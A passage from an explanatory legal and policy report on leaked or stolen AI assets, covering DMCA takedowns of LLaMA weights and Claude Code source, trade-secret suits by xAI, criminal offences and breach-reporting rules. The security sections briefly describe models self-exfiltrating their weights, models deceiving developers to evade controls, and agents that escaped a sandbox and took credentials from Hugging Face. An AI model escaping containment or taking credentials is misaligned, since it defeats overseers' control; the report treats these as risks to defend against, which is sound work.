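1. The copyright owner sends a notice to the host's designated agent. As PolicyRisk summarises the statute, the notice needs a signature, the sender's contact details, the name of the work, the location of the copy, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner.
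2. The host removes the material and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, which contains a sworn statement that the removal was a mistake. The user also has to give a name and address and accept that a US federal court may hear the dispute.
4. The host passes the counter-notice to the owner.
5. The host restores the material unless the owner sues. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, it must wait at least ten business days and no more than fourteen.

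Even if the user files a counter-notice on the first day, the material stays offline for at least two weeks unless the sender withdraws the takedown notice. Someone who posted a leak anonymously is unlikely to file a counter-notice, because it would give their name to the laboratory.

Terms.Law's *DMCA Takedown Counter Notice Demand Letters* (2025) explains that a person who knowingly makes a false claim about infringement in a notice or counter-notice can owe damages, including the other side's legal fees. The falsehood must be material. An honest mistake doesn't count, so the rule deters fraud much more than it deters carelessness.

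The DMCA takedown procedure covers only copyright. Copyright usually protects a memo's wording, but not the facts and ideas in it, and the DMCA does not require a host to act on a complaint based only on confidentiality.

### Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who asked for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, they total about 236 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in a little over five hours. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's research page on GitHub.

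Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta began sending takedown requests. Vice quotes one that called a posted model an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Vice reports that this copy was on GitHub, but Clément Delangue of Hugging Face publicised the request, so the copy may well have been on Hugging Face. Delangue warned users not to upload the weights.

According to GitHub's archive, GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, to 403 repositories. Most were forks, which are linked copies that users make of somebody else's repository. GitHub disabled the entire network of linked repositories because it contained more than 100 repositories and Meta had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

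The notices removed LLaMA from the most convenient places and probably made established companies wary of using the leaked copy. They could do little about the torrent, because BitTorrent has no central host to notify. In June, eleven weeks after the GitHub notice, two US senators wrote to Meta that the full model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The senators were criticising Meta's vetting, so they had a reason to stress how far the model had spread, but the notices would not have stopped it from spreading.

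Meta could also have sued whoever broke the licence, if it had identified them. That claim would not have applied to the thousands of downloaders who had never signed the licence.

### The Claude Code source, 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a file that exposed the program's source code. The security company Trend Micro traces the mistake to the list of files that the packaging software should leave out. The list did not include source maps, which link a program's compact published form to the code its programmers wrote. Anthropic's build tool creates these maps by default, so everyone who installed the release received one.

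The file was 59.8 megabytes, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a repost of a PC Mag article. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a blog post on wshoffner.dev, counts 1,900 source files and 512,000 lines of code. It adds that the map pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, so the package may have linked to the full code rather than contained it. In either case, the code was exposed and then leaked without a breach.

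Anthropic withdrew the release, blamed human error and said the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the code was for the software that gives Anthropic's language models their tools and instructions, and did not explain how the models themselves work.

GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories, reporting that it had acted against an "entire network", as it had with LLaMA. TechDefused reports that the network included legitimate forks of a Claude Code repository that Anthropic itself had made public. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the repository Anthropic named was part of that network and that the wider removal was an accident. It therefore seems wrong to describe the repositories as more than 8,100 takedown requests, as heise online does, or as more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the code, as GigaLaw's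 *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* does.

Anthropic reduced its claim to one repository and 96 forks, withdrawing about 99% of the removals. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), one affected developer, known as Theo, had a fork that contained no leaked code, only a small edit of his own. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the episode an abuse of the DMCA and said it was illegal to file a notice against something that doesn't infringe copyright. The notice did reach people who had done nothing wrong, but they would have trouble winning damages without evidence that Anthropic knew this when it sent the notice.

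A laboratory can avoid the problem by listing each infringing address instead of claiming a whole network. At two minutes per repository, someone could have checked all 97 in just over three hours. People would have made more copies in that time, which is presumably why the broader claim was tempting.

Corsummit, citing a report by Decrypt, states that mirrors appeared on decentralised platforms within minutes of the takedowns. A South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, also used an AI tool to rebuild the program's core design in another programming language within hours, and published the result as claw-code.

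Corsummit is too confident in calling claw-code a "clean-room" rewrite that avoids the DMCA entirely. In a real clean-room project, one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Copyright doesn't cover a program's ideas or functions, so this method is usually safe. But a direct translation into another programming language can still infringe, and a rewrite made within hours of a leak raises the question of what material the AI tool was given.

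### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

Meta's takedown notices did not settle whether copyright covers weights, because a host can remove weights without deciding that the sender owns them. No US court appears to have settled the question since.

The argument against copyright in a model's weights starts from the rule that a work must have a human author. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data better, and nobody chooses the individual numbers or could explain their values. The high cost of training would not help the owner either, because the US Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that labour alone does not create copyright.

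A laboratory could reply that its employees chose the architecture, the data and the training settings, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light but leaves the camera to record the image. It could also point out that copyright covers machine code, although a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) produces it. That comparison is weak, because a compiler translates text that somebody wrote, and weights are not a translation of any such text. The photograph is a better comparison, but a photographer has a fair idea of how the picture will look, while an engineer can predict roughly how a model will behave but not what its weights will be.

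In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author of an image, so the court did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough. A laboratory would name its engineers as authors. Its opponents could still cite the human-author requirement, but the ruling doesn't settle whether the engineers' involvement would meet it.

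The same doubt affects code that a model wrote, and wshoffner.dev uses it to argue that Anthropic may not own Claude Code. Even if a model wrote most of the lines, copyright could still cover the parts people wrote and perhaps their selection and arrangement of the rest. Someone who posts the complete program copies those parts too. A developer who took only machine-written portions would be in a stronger position.

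Because it is uncertain whether model weights qualify for copyright, a laboratory that sincerely believes they do is not knowingly making a false claim when it sends a takedown notice, even if a court later disagrees. But a user who sends a counter-notice could force the laboratory either to defend the claim in court or to let the file go back up. Trade-secret law is a firmer basis than copyright for claims over weights.

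### What a trade-secret claim requires

Companies can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden's running commentary on the xAI cases, the owner has to show that a trade secret exists, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means.

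A trade secret must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Weights, source code, data and training methods can qualify, but not everything a laboratory marks confidential does. An insight that competitors have already published does not qualify, however carefully the laboratory guards it. The owner must also identify the secret precisely enough for the defendant to answer the claim. Beck Reed Riden cites law professor John Villasenor's warning that a plaintiff cannot just claim whatever a competitor's mysterious algorithm is doing.

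Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to keep the secret, but not independent discovery or reverse engineering. A competitor that works out a technique by studying a lawfully obtained product has therefore not stolen the technique, although it may have broken a contract.

Reasonable protection does not have to be perfect, or nobody who suffered a theft could ever sue. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li gives an idea of what a laboratory will put before a court:

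- confidentiality agreements, which employees sign when they join;
- a certificate on departure that they have returned or deleted everything;
- background checks and security training;
- disk encryption on employees' devices;
- software that looks for signs of copying.

In its later case against OpenAI, xAI added that only a small group could read its model's code and that it watched for unusual downloads. These measures cost far less than RAND's higher security levels, and a laboratory that satisfied a judge with them could still be an easy target for an intelligence agency.

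Publication can end trade secret protection, because a trade secret must not be generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against posting a program that defeated DVD copy protection, because the program had already spread around the world. The court accepted that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret, so a laboratory that finds its training recipe on a little-read forum has a good reason to get it removed the same day. Once thousands of developers had the Claude Code source, Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that the exposed code was still secret. Copyright survives publication, so the takedown notices could still work.

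The person who first leaks a secret still owes damages for destroying it, even if no order can restore it.

### Injunctions, seizure and damages

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A temporary restraining order is an emergency version that lasts for days or weeks, and a preliminary injunction can last until trial. The DTSA allows injunctions against threatened as well as actual misuse. However, a court may not stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know, and needs evidence of a threat, such as copied files.

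In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order officers to seize property without warning its holder. The owner must show, among other things, that the holder would probably ignore an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days. This could work well for a stolen laptop with the only copy of some weights, but not for a file that people in 20 countries have downloaded.

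Damages can include the owner's loss and any further gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount. Suppose a theft costs a laboratory $2 million in lost sales and saves a competitor another $10 million in research. The award would be $12 million, or as much as $36 million if the theft was wilful and malicious. Whether the laboratory can collect it depends on the defendant's wealth. xAI says Li had sold about $7 million of its stock, far less than the billions of dollars of research that it says his files could save a competitor.

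### xAI against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train its model, Grok. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to a personal account, and deleted logs to hide the copying. He resigned three days later, and on 1 August he certified in writing that he had returned everything.

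xAI found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of its security logs, 17 days after it allegedly took place, which was far sooner than Google found Ding's uploads. According to the complaint, Li then met xAI's lawyers twice, with his own lawyer present, and admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files. He later agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. xAI says it held off suing because he seemed to be cooperating, then discovered that he had changed the password of the most important account on the day it first wrote to him and now said he could not remember it. Li has denied wrongdoing.

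If xAI's account is right, the departure certificate did not secure the files, but it allowed xAI to sue for breach of contract and fraud as well as misuse of trade secrets. xAI can also prove a signature more easily than a secret's economic value.

xAI sued on 28 August. Judge Rita Lin's order five days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), told Li to:

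- hand over his personal devices and accounts for up to 14 days of forensic examination;
- list every place where he had stored xAI's information;
- stop using, sharing or deleting any of it;
- stay out of generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that all its information was gone;
- answer questions under oath within ten days.

Judge Lin limited the order to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, and let him buy new ones. The employment ban was still severe, particularly because xAI would decide when the condition for ending it had been met and had no reason to hurry. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless the court or the parties extended it.

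A criminal investigation complicated the civil case. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room and seized phones, computers and notebooks. According to Beck Reed Riden, Li then argued that listing where he had kept the files would force him to testify against himself, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. On 9 September Judge Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning but could refuse individual questions on that ground. The ruling also let xAI seek evidence from other people immediately. Because the case is civil, the court may hold Li's refusals to answer against him.

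### xAI against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI, and xAI accused two, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew of any secret.

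On a motion like this, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. Judge Lin decided in February 2026 that they would not. xAI had alleged that engineers copied files while negotiating with an OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging service, but had not alleged that OpenAI did anything to obtain those files. Courthouse News quotes her conclusion: "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation."

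Some American states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. California rejects this argument because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, which the state does not allow. A laboratory there has to show what the new employer did.

xAI says Li accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned on 28 July. OpenAI says it made the offer that day and that he accepted by 1 August. If OpenAI is right, the offer came three days after the alleged copying. That would make it harder to argue that the offer was a reward for the files, although Li and OpenAI had been talking before then.

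xAI's early success against Li may also have hurt its claim against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden argues that because the restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, xAI could not say that OpenAI had put his files to use. But his planned start date, 19 August, had passed two weeks before the order, so OpenAI may have dropped him already for its own reasons.

Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise the complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June she dismissed the case for good. She considered it routine to ask candidates about earlier work and thought that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they asked, according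 to Stempel's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The dismissal came before xAI could demand OpenAI's internal records, which may be the only place where evidence of use would exist. It does not show that nobody took xAI's code, and the suit against Li was still open in June. Judge Lin's approach protects companies from expensive searches based on suspicion, and engineers from employers who sue to discourage people from leaving, but it also makes a careful thief very hard to catch.

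A hiring dispute can still lead to an injunction when the evidence is better. In April 2026 another California federal judge barred a company that supplies data services to AI developers from using or destroying information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

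### Proving that a competitor used the secret

If xAI's case had gone further, xAI would have had to show that its code shaped something inside OpenAI's systems. Beck Reed Riden points to earlier software cases in which plaintiffs showed this from the outside. In one, a competitor's program contained the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's, which independent programmers were unlikely to have produced.

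In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the court granted a preliminary injunction to the self-driving company WeRide, whose former chief executive had founded a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide's, the only position in which WeRide's code would have been useful.

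The argument from speed will often be weaker for AI models. Leading laboratories already have large research teams, and their models improve every few months, so a sudden gain has many possible causes. Stolen weights would be easier to recognise, since statistical tests can link two related models if a court orders access to both. A stolen training recipe may leave nothing to compare except the defendant's notes and code history. A laboratory should therefore demand that the other side preserve those records as soon as it has grounds to sue.

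A plaintiff who sues on thin evidence risks having to pay the defendant's legal fees. The DTSA allows such awards if the plaintiff brought the claim in bad faith, which OpenAI accused xAI of doing. These awards are rare because most courts require proof both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive.

### The criminal offences

Prosecutors, not the laboratory, decide whether to bring criminal charges. Four federal offences cover most of the conduct described so far. The penalties are the usual maximum prison terms for one count.

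| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | The defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret connected with interstate or foreign commerce, intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would suffer | 10 years |
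| Unauthorised computer access (§ 1030) | The defendant intentionally entered a computer, or a part of it, without authorisation and obtained information | 1 year for a first offence, or 5 if it was for gain, furthered another crime or tort, or involved information worth more than $5,000 |
| Interception (§ 2511) | The defendant intentionally used a device to capture a private conversation without the consent of anyone taking part | 5 years |

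The first two offences differ in whether a foreign government is involved. A thief who takes a design for his own start-up commits ordinary theft, even if the start-up is abroad, so Ding's theft convictions could stand without the espionage ones.

The computer offence applies more readily to outsiders than to insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who misuses information they were allowed to open does not exceed their authorised access. An engineer who copies files he is allowed to read for his job has therefore probably not committed this crime, though he may have committed trade-secret theft. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password has a much weaker defence, even if nothing he reads is a trade secret.

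Whether an interception is illegal does not depend on what was said, so prosecutors in the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, do not have to prove that any meeting contained valuable information. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it matters who was in the room and whether any of them had agreed to the recording. California law is stricter and normally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

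The maximum penalties are a poor guide to actual sentences. Beck Reed Riden cites Xiaorong You, a chemist who received 14 years for stealing formulas for drink-can coatings after a jury convicted her of economic espionage and other crimes. It also cites Klaus Pflugbeil, who received two years after pleading guilty to conspiring to send an electric-car company's secrets. Ding's sentence was shorter than either.

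## Reporting a breach to authorities and those affected

A laboratory has less choice about reporting a breach than about suing the thief, because several laws require it to tell a regulator, its investors or the people whose data it lost. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for other events, such as the theft of customer records or a model hurting somebody. A laboratory could therefore lose its most valuable model and clearly be required to report the loss under only one of these laws.

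### Who must report what, and when

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that have signed it | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including copied weights | The same | 5 days after learning that the model was involved |
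| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after learning of the incident |
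| US securities rules (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incidents | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority, and the people themselves if the risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware; people without undue delay |
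| California's data breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | Loss of certain unencrypted personal information | Residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovery; the attorney general 15 days after the residents |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's duty to report, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, sets no deadline in days. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way to show that they comply. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These are presumably calendar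 days, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere.

The Code defines the exfiltration of weights as "access or transfer" by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so it covers a human thief and an intruder who opens the weights without copying them. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention stolen weights, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a theft that has hurt nobody. The AI Office might answer that losing a model worth hundreds of millions of euros is serious harm to property.

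California's law is narrower. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it counts unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if death or bodily injury results. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A fall in share value does not count as damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so a theft that halved a laboratory's market value would not qualify on that ground.

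Summaries of these laws can mislead. The statute counts the 15 days from discovery of the incident, as Davis Wright Tremaine's summary does, but an analysis by the California Legislature counts them from the incident itself. Under that reading, a laboratory that discovered a theft after three weeks would already have missed the deadline.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhaul of it in March 2026. The first version covered the theft or escape of weights if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The change simplified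 compliance for companies operating in both states, but probably removed the only American rule aimed at stolen weights as such.

The securities rules protect investors. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, and a company has to decide whether it is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have to comply because they are publicly listed, but a privately owned laboratory does not.

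### The EU duty to secure the model

Article 55 also requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115* lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the risks lawmakers had in mind, and suggests securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights. The Code's detailed measures mostly cover weights, so a signatory could carry them out and still protect its research methods poorly.

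Each signatory to the Code sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, and outside attackers with the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months, up to €1 million and major infrastructure. This is RAND's OC3 almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. The minimum is therefore close to security level 3, which is roughly where the *Financial Times* report of December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. A company must also consider any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do, and the AI Office could reasonably argue that the most capable models attract intelligence agencies.

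The Code counts AI models among the possible insiders. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the laboratory, after which it might run somewhere the laboratory cannot switch it off. The specific safeguard is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the model's programs can reach. Several measures against human thieves would help too:

- a register of every device that holds the weights;
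- an alert if anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage;
- encryption in storage and in transit;
- a limit on the rate at which data can leave.

The last of these slows a model and a human thief equally, because the file is the same size in both cases.

A sandbox's security depends on the software around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandbox and took credentials and code, which are so small that a limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed them. It is easier to stop a model from moving its weights than to stop it from doing damage elsewhere while its weights stay in place.

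The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for the weights, since a thief could get a better model for free, but less sense for the techniques that a thief might work out from the weights. The exemption will also cover more models as open ones improve.

### How the Commission can enforce it

Only the European Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can demand documents from a provider and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary.

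*Article 93* lists the measures the European Commission can then request. It may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation and legal representatives. It may ask the provider to take measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The first power doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the security duty, so the Commission would have to use one of the others against a laboratory with weak defences. Withdrawing a model from sale can put pressure on a careless company, but it doesn't affect a copy that a thief already has.

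The Commission can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Large fines matter less if the regulator cannot judge the evidence. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's security chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act depends on technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for, and that occasional checks are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The July attack supports the second point. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within two days of the company's first repair, so a regulator who requested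 documents that week would have received descriptions of a system that had already changed.

### A theft discovered on a Thursday

Suppose a privately owned laboratory has signed the Code, has annual revenue of several billion dollars, and has trained a model large enough to be covered by all three AI laws. On Monday 1 February 2027 an intruder copies the weights. Security staff find the transfer at 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. Nobody has been hurt.

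| Rule | Triggered? | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes | Thursday; the first report is due on Tuesday 9 February |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the theft is a serious incident | Thursday, with no fixed end |
| SB 53 | No | If the laboratory discovers that the theft has caused death or injury |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | As in California |
| US securities rules | No, because the company is private | If it were listed and judged the theft material on Monday 8 February, it would have until Friday 12 February |
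| GDPR | Only if the intruder also obtained personal data | Thursday at 9 a.m.; 72 hours end on Sunday at 9 a.m. |
| California's data breach law | Not by the weights alone | If the intruder also took residents' unencrypted records, Thursday; notices are due by 6 March |

The reporting deadlines all run from when the laboratory discovers the theft, not from Monday, when it happened. A laboratory that looks carefully for intruders therefore has to report sooner than one that barely looks, which gives laboratories a reason not to look. Counting from the theft would be worse, because a company that discovered it late would already have missed the deadline and might prefer to keep quiet. A duty to monitor for intruders is a better solution, and the Code includes one in its security measures.

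It could be hard to tell whether the GDPR row applies to stolen model weights. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone can extract real people's details from the weights with reasonable effort, stealing the weights may also be a breach of personal data. A laboratory would want to test for this in advance, because the 72-hour reporting deadline leaves little time to do so after a theft.

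Suppose that in June a criminal gang uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The theft becomes a critical safety incident under California law, and the laboratory presumably has 15 days from discovering the connection to report it. By then the gang has had the model for four months. Someone also has to establish that the gang used this model, which could be difficult if the gang ran the copy on its own machines.

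Lawmakers may have had good reasons for requiring an injury. The requirement spares regulators reports of minor intrusions, and a laboratory that loses its best model has its own reasons to call the FBI. But the laboratory may also have reasons not to call, such as an upcoming share sale. Requiring a report of any confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights would produce few reports, because such thefts seem to be rare, and would give officials a chance to act before somebody gets hurt.

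### How long companies have waited

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's executives had told employees at an April 2023 meeting about an intrusion into the company's messaging system that year. They had also informed the board, but not the public or the FBI. The public therefore learned of the breach at least 14 months after the staff did.

The *Times* reported that the executives saw no need to announce the breach because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not consider it a threat to national security because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason is fair for customers, who had no passwords to change. The second is weak because OpenAI judged the intruder's connections without asking the agency best placed to know about them, and because a private individual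 can sell what he takes.

Probably none of the rules in the table would force OpenAI to disclose the same breach today. According to the company, the intruder took no weights or customer data, and he hurt nobody. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers a model's "associated assets", but only when they leave "secure storage", and a company-wide chat channel hardly qualifies. Data protection law might apply to employees' names and messages, though the company could argue that the risk to employees was slight.

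The companies were much quicker in July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, a day after its responders matched the evidence. If the five-day rule applied, the first report to the AI Office would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI's announcement came more than three weeks after an alert on 27 June that its staff did not treat as a breach. A deadline that runs from awareness would have done little to shorten that delay, because for most of it OpenAI had not recognised what was happening.

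OpenAI took longer to report its own losses. The technical report that disclosed its agents' access to its stored secrets appeared 38 days after the event. This delay is easier to defend because the secrets opened OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI itself had to replace them, and other intruders could have learned what to look for from an early announcement.

### When to tell, and how much

Early notice is most valuable when the recipient can act on it. Suppose a thief has a large collection of stolen access tokens and tries 5% of the remaining ones each day. After five days he has tried 23% of them, and after 38 days 86%. Users who hear on the first day can cancel nearly all their tokens before he tries them. If the thief has taken a model's weights instead, the model's users can do nothing, but an intelligence agency might trace the copy and a hosting company might notice someone running it.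 It therefore makes sense to tell the authorities about stolen weights at once, even if the public has to wait.

Early notices are often partly wrong. Hugging Face's was, but the mistakes did little harm because its advice to replace access tokens was still right. Wrongly blaming a country or an employee would be much harder to undo, so an early notice should usually leave out who was behind the breach.

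The rules let companies report before they have all the facts. A signatory to the Code can state in its first report that some information is not yet available. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The GDPR lets a company supply information in stages, SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, and a listed company can amend its filing. Waiting for certainty is therefore a poor excuse for missing a deadline, though a company may reasonably fear that a regulator will use an early mistake against it. The Code says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, whether this will hold in practice.

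Little research addresses how incident reporting systems should treat a stolen model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries but leaves out cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

Publishing details of a breach can help the next attacker. The securities rules sensibly let a company omit technical information that would impede its response or repairs. The US attorney general can also delay a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Once a company has closed the route that an intruder used, describing it helps other companies with the same software more than it helps attackers, who can often find such flaws themselves. Until then, the company's public notice should state what the intruder took without describing the route.

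Confidential reports avoid most of this danger, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets in them. But outsiders cannot check them, and a regulator that collects details of every laboratory's weaknesses becomes an attractive target for attackers. The regulator should protect those files at least as well as the laboratories are supposed to protect their own.

### What a useful notice contains

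California's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a report to give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model. New York will require the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher. A company can write such a report in an hour, but the recipient learns little from it about what to do.

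A first report under the EU Code covers more. It includes when the incident started and ended, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its part in them, the laboratory's response, and what the laboratory recommends that the authorities do. The recommendation is particularly useful because the laboratory usually knows better than the regulator who else might be in danger. The cause and any related near misses can wait for later reports. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

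None of these lists asks how complete the company's records are, which often determines how much its reassurances are worth. For the invented theft, a good first report might read:

> At 9 a.m. on 4 February we found that someone had copied the complete weights of one unreleased model on 1 February. The intruder used an employee's account, which we closed at 9.25 a.m. We have found no sign that the intruder reached customers' data, but we have examined logs from only two of the three systems involved. We do not know who the intruder is or whether the employee took part. We know of no injuries. The copy can run without our safeguards and is good at finding software flaws. We suggest warning hosting companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Our next report will follow on 12 February, or sooner if we find that the intruder reached personal data.

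The sentence about the logs matters most because, without it, "no access to customers' data" would sound like a finding about all three systems. The report also distinguishes what the intruder copied from what he might have reached, and it does not accuse the employee, whose password he may have stolen.

A notice to customers should be shorter than a report to authorities and start with what customers need to do. If their access keys may have been exposed, the first sentence should tell them to replace the keys and the second should explain how. They also need the dates of the exposure, so they can search their own logs, and a contact who will answer questions. If customers don't need to do anything, the notice should say so.
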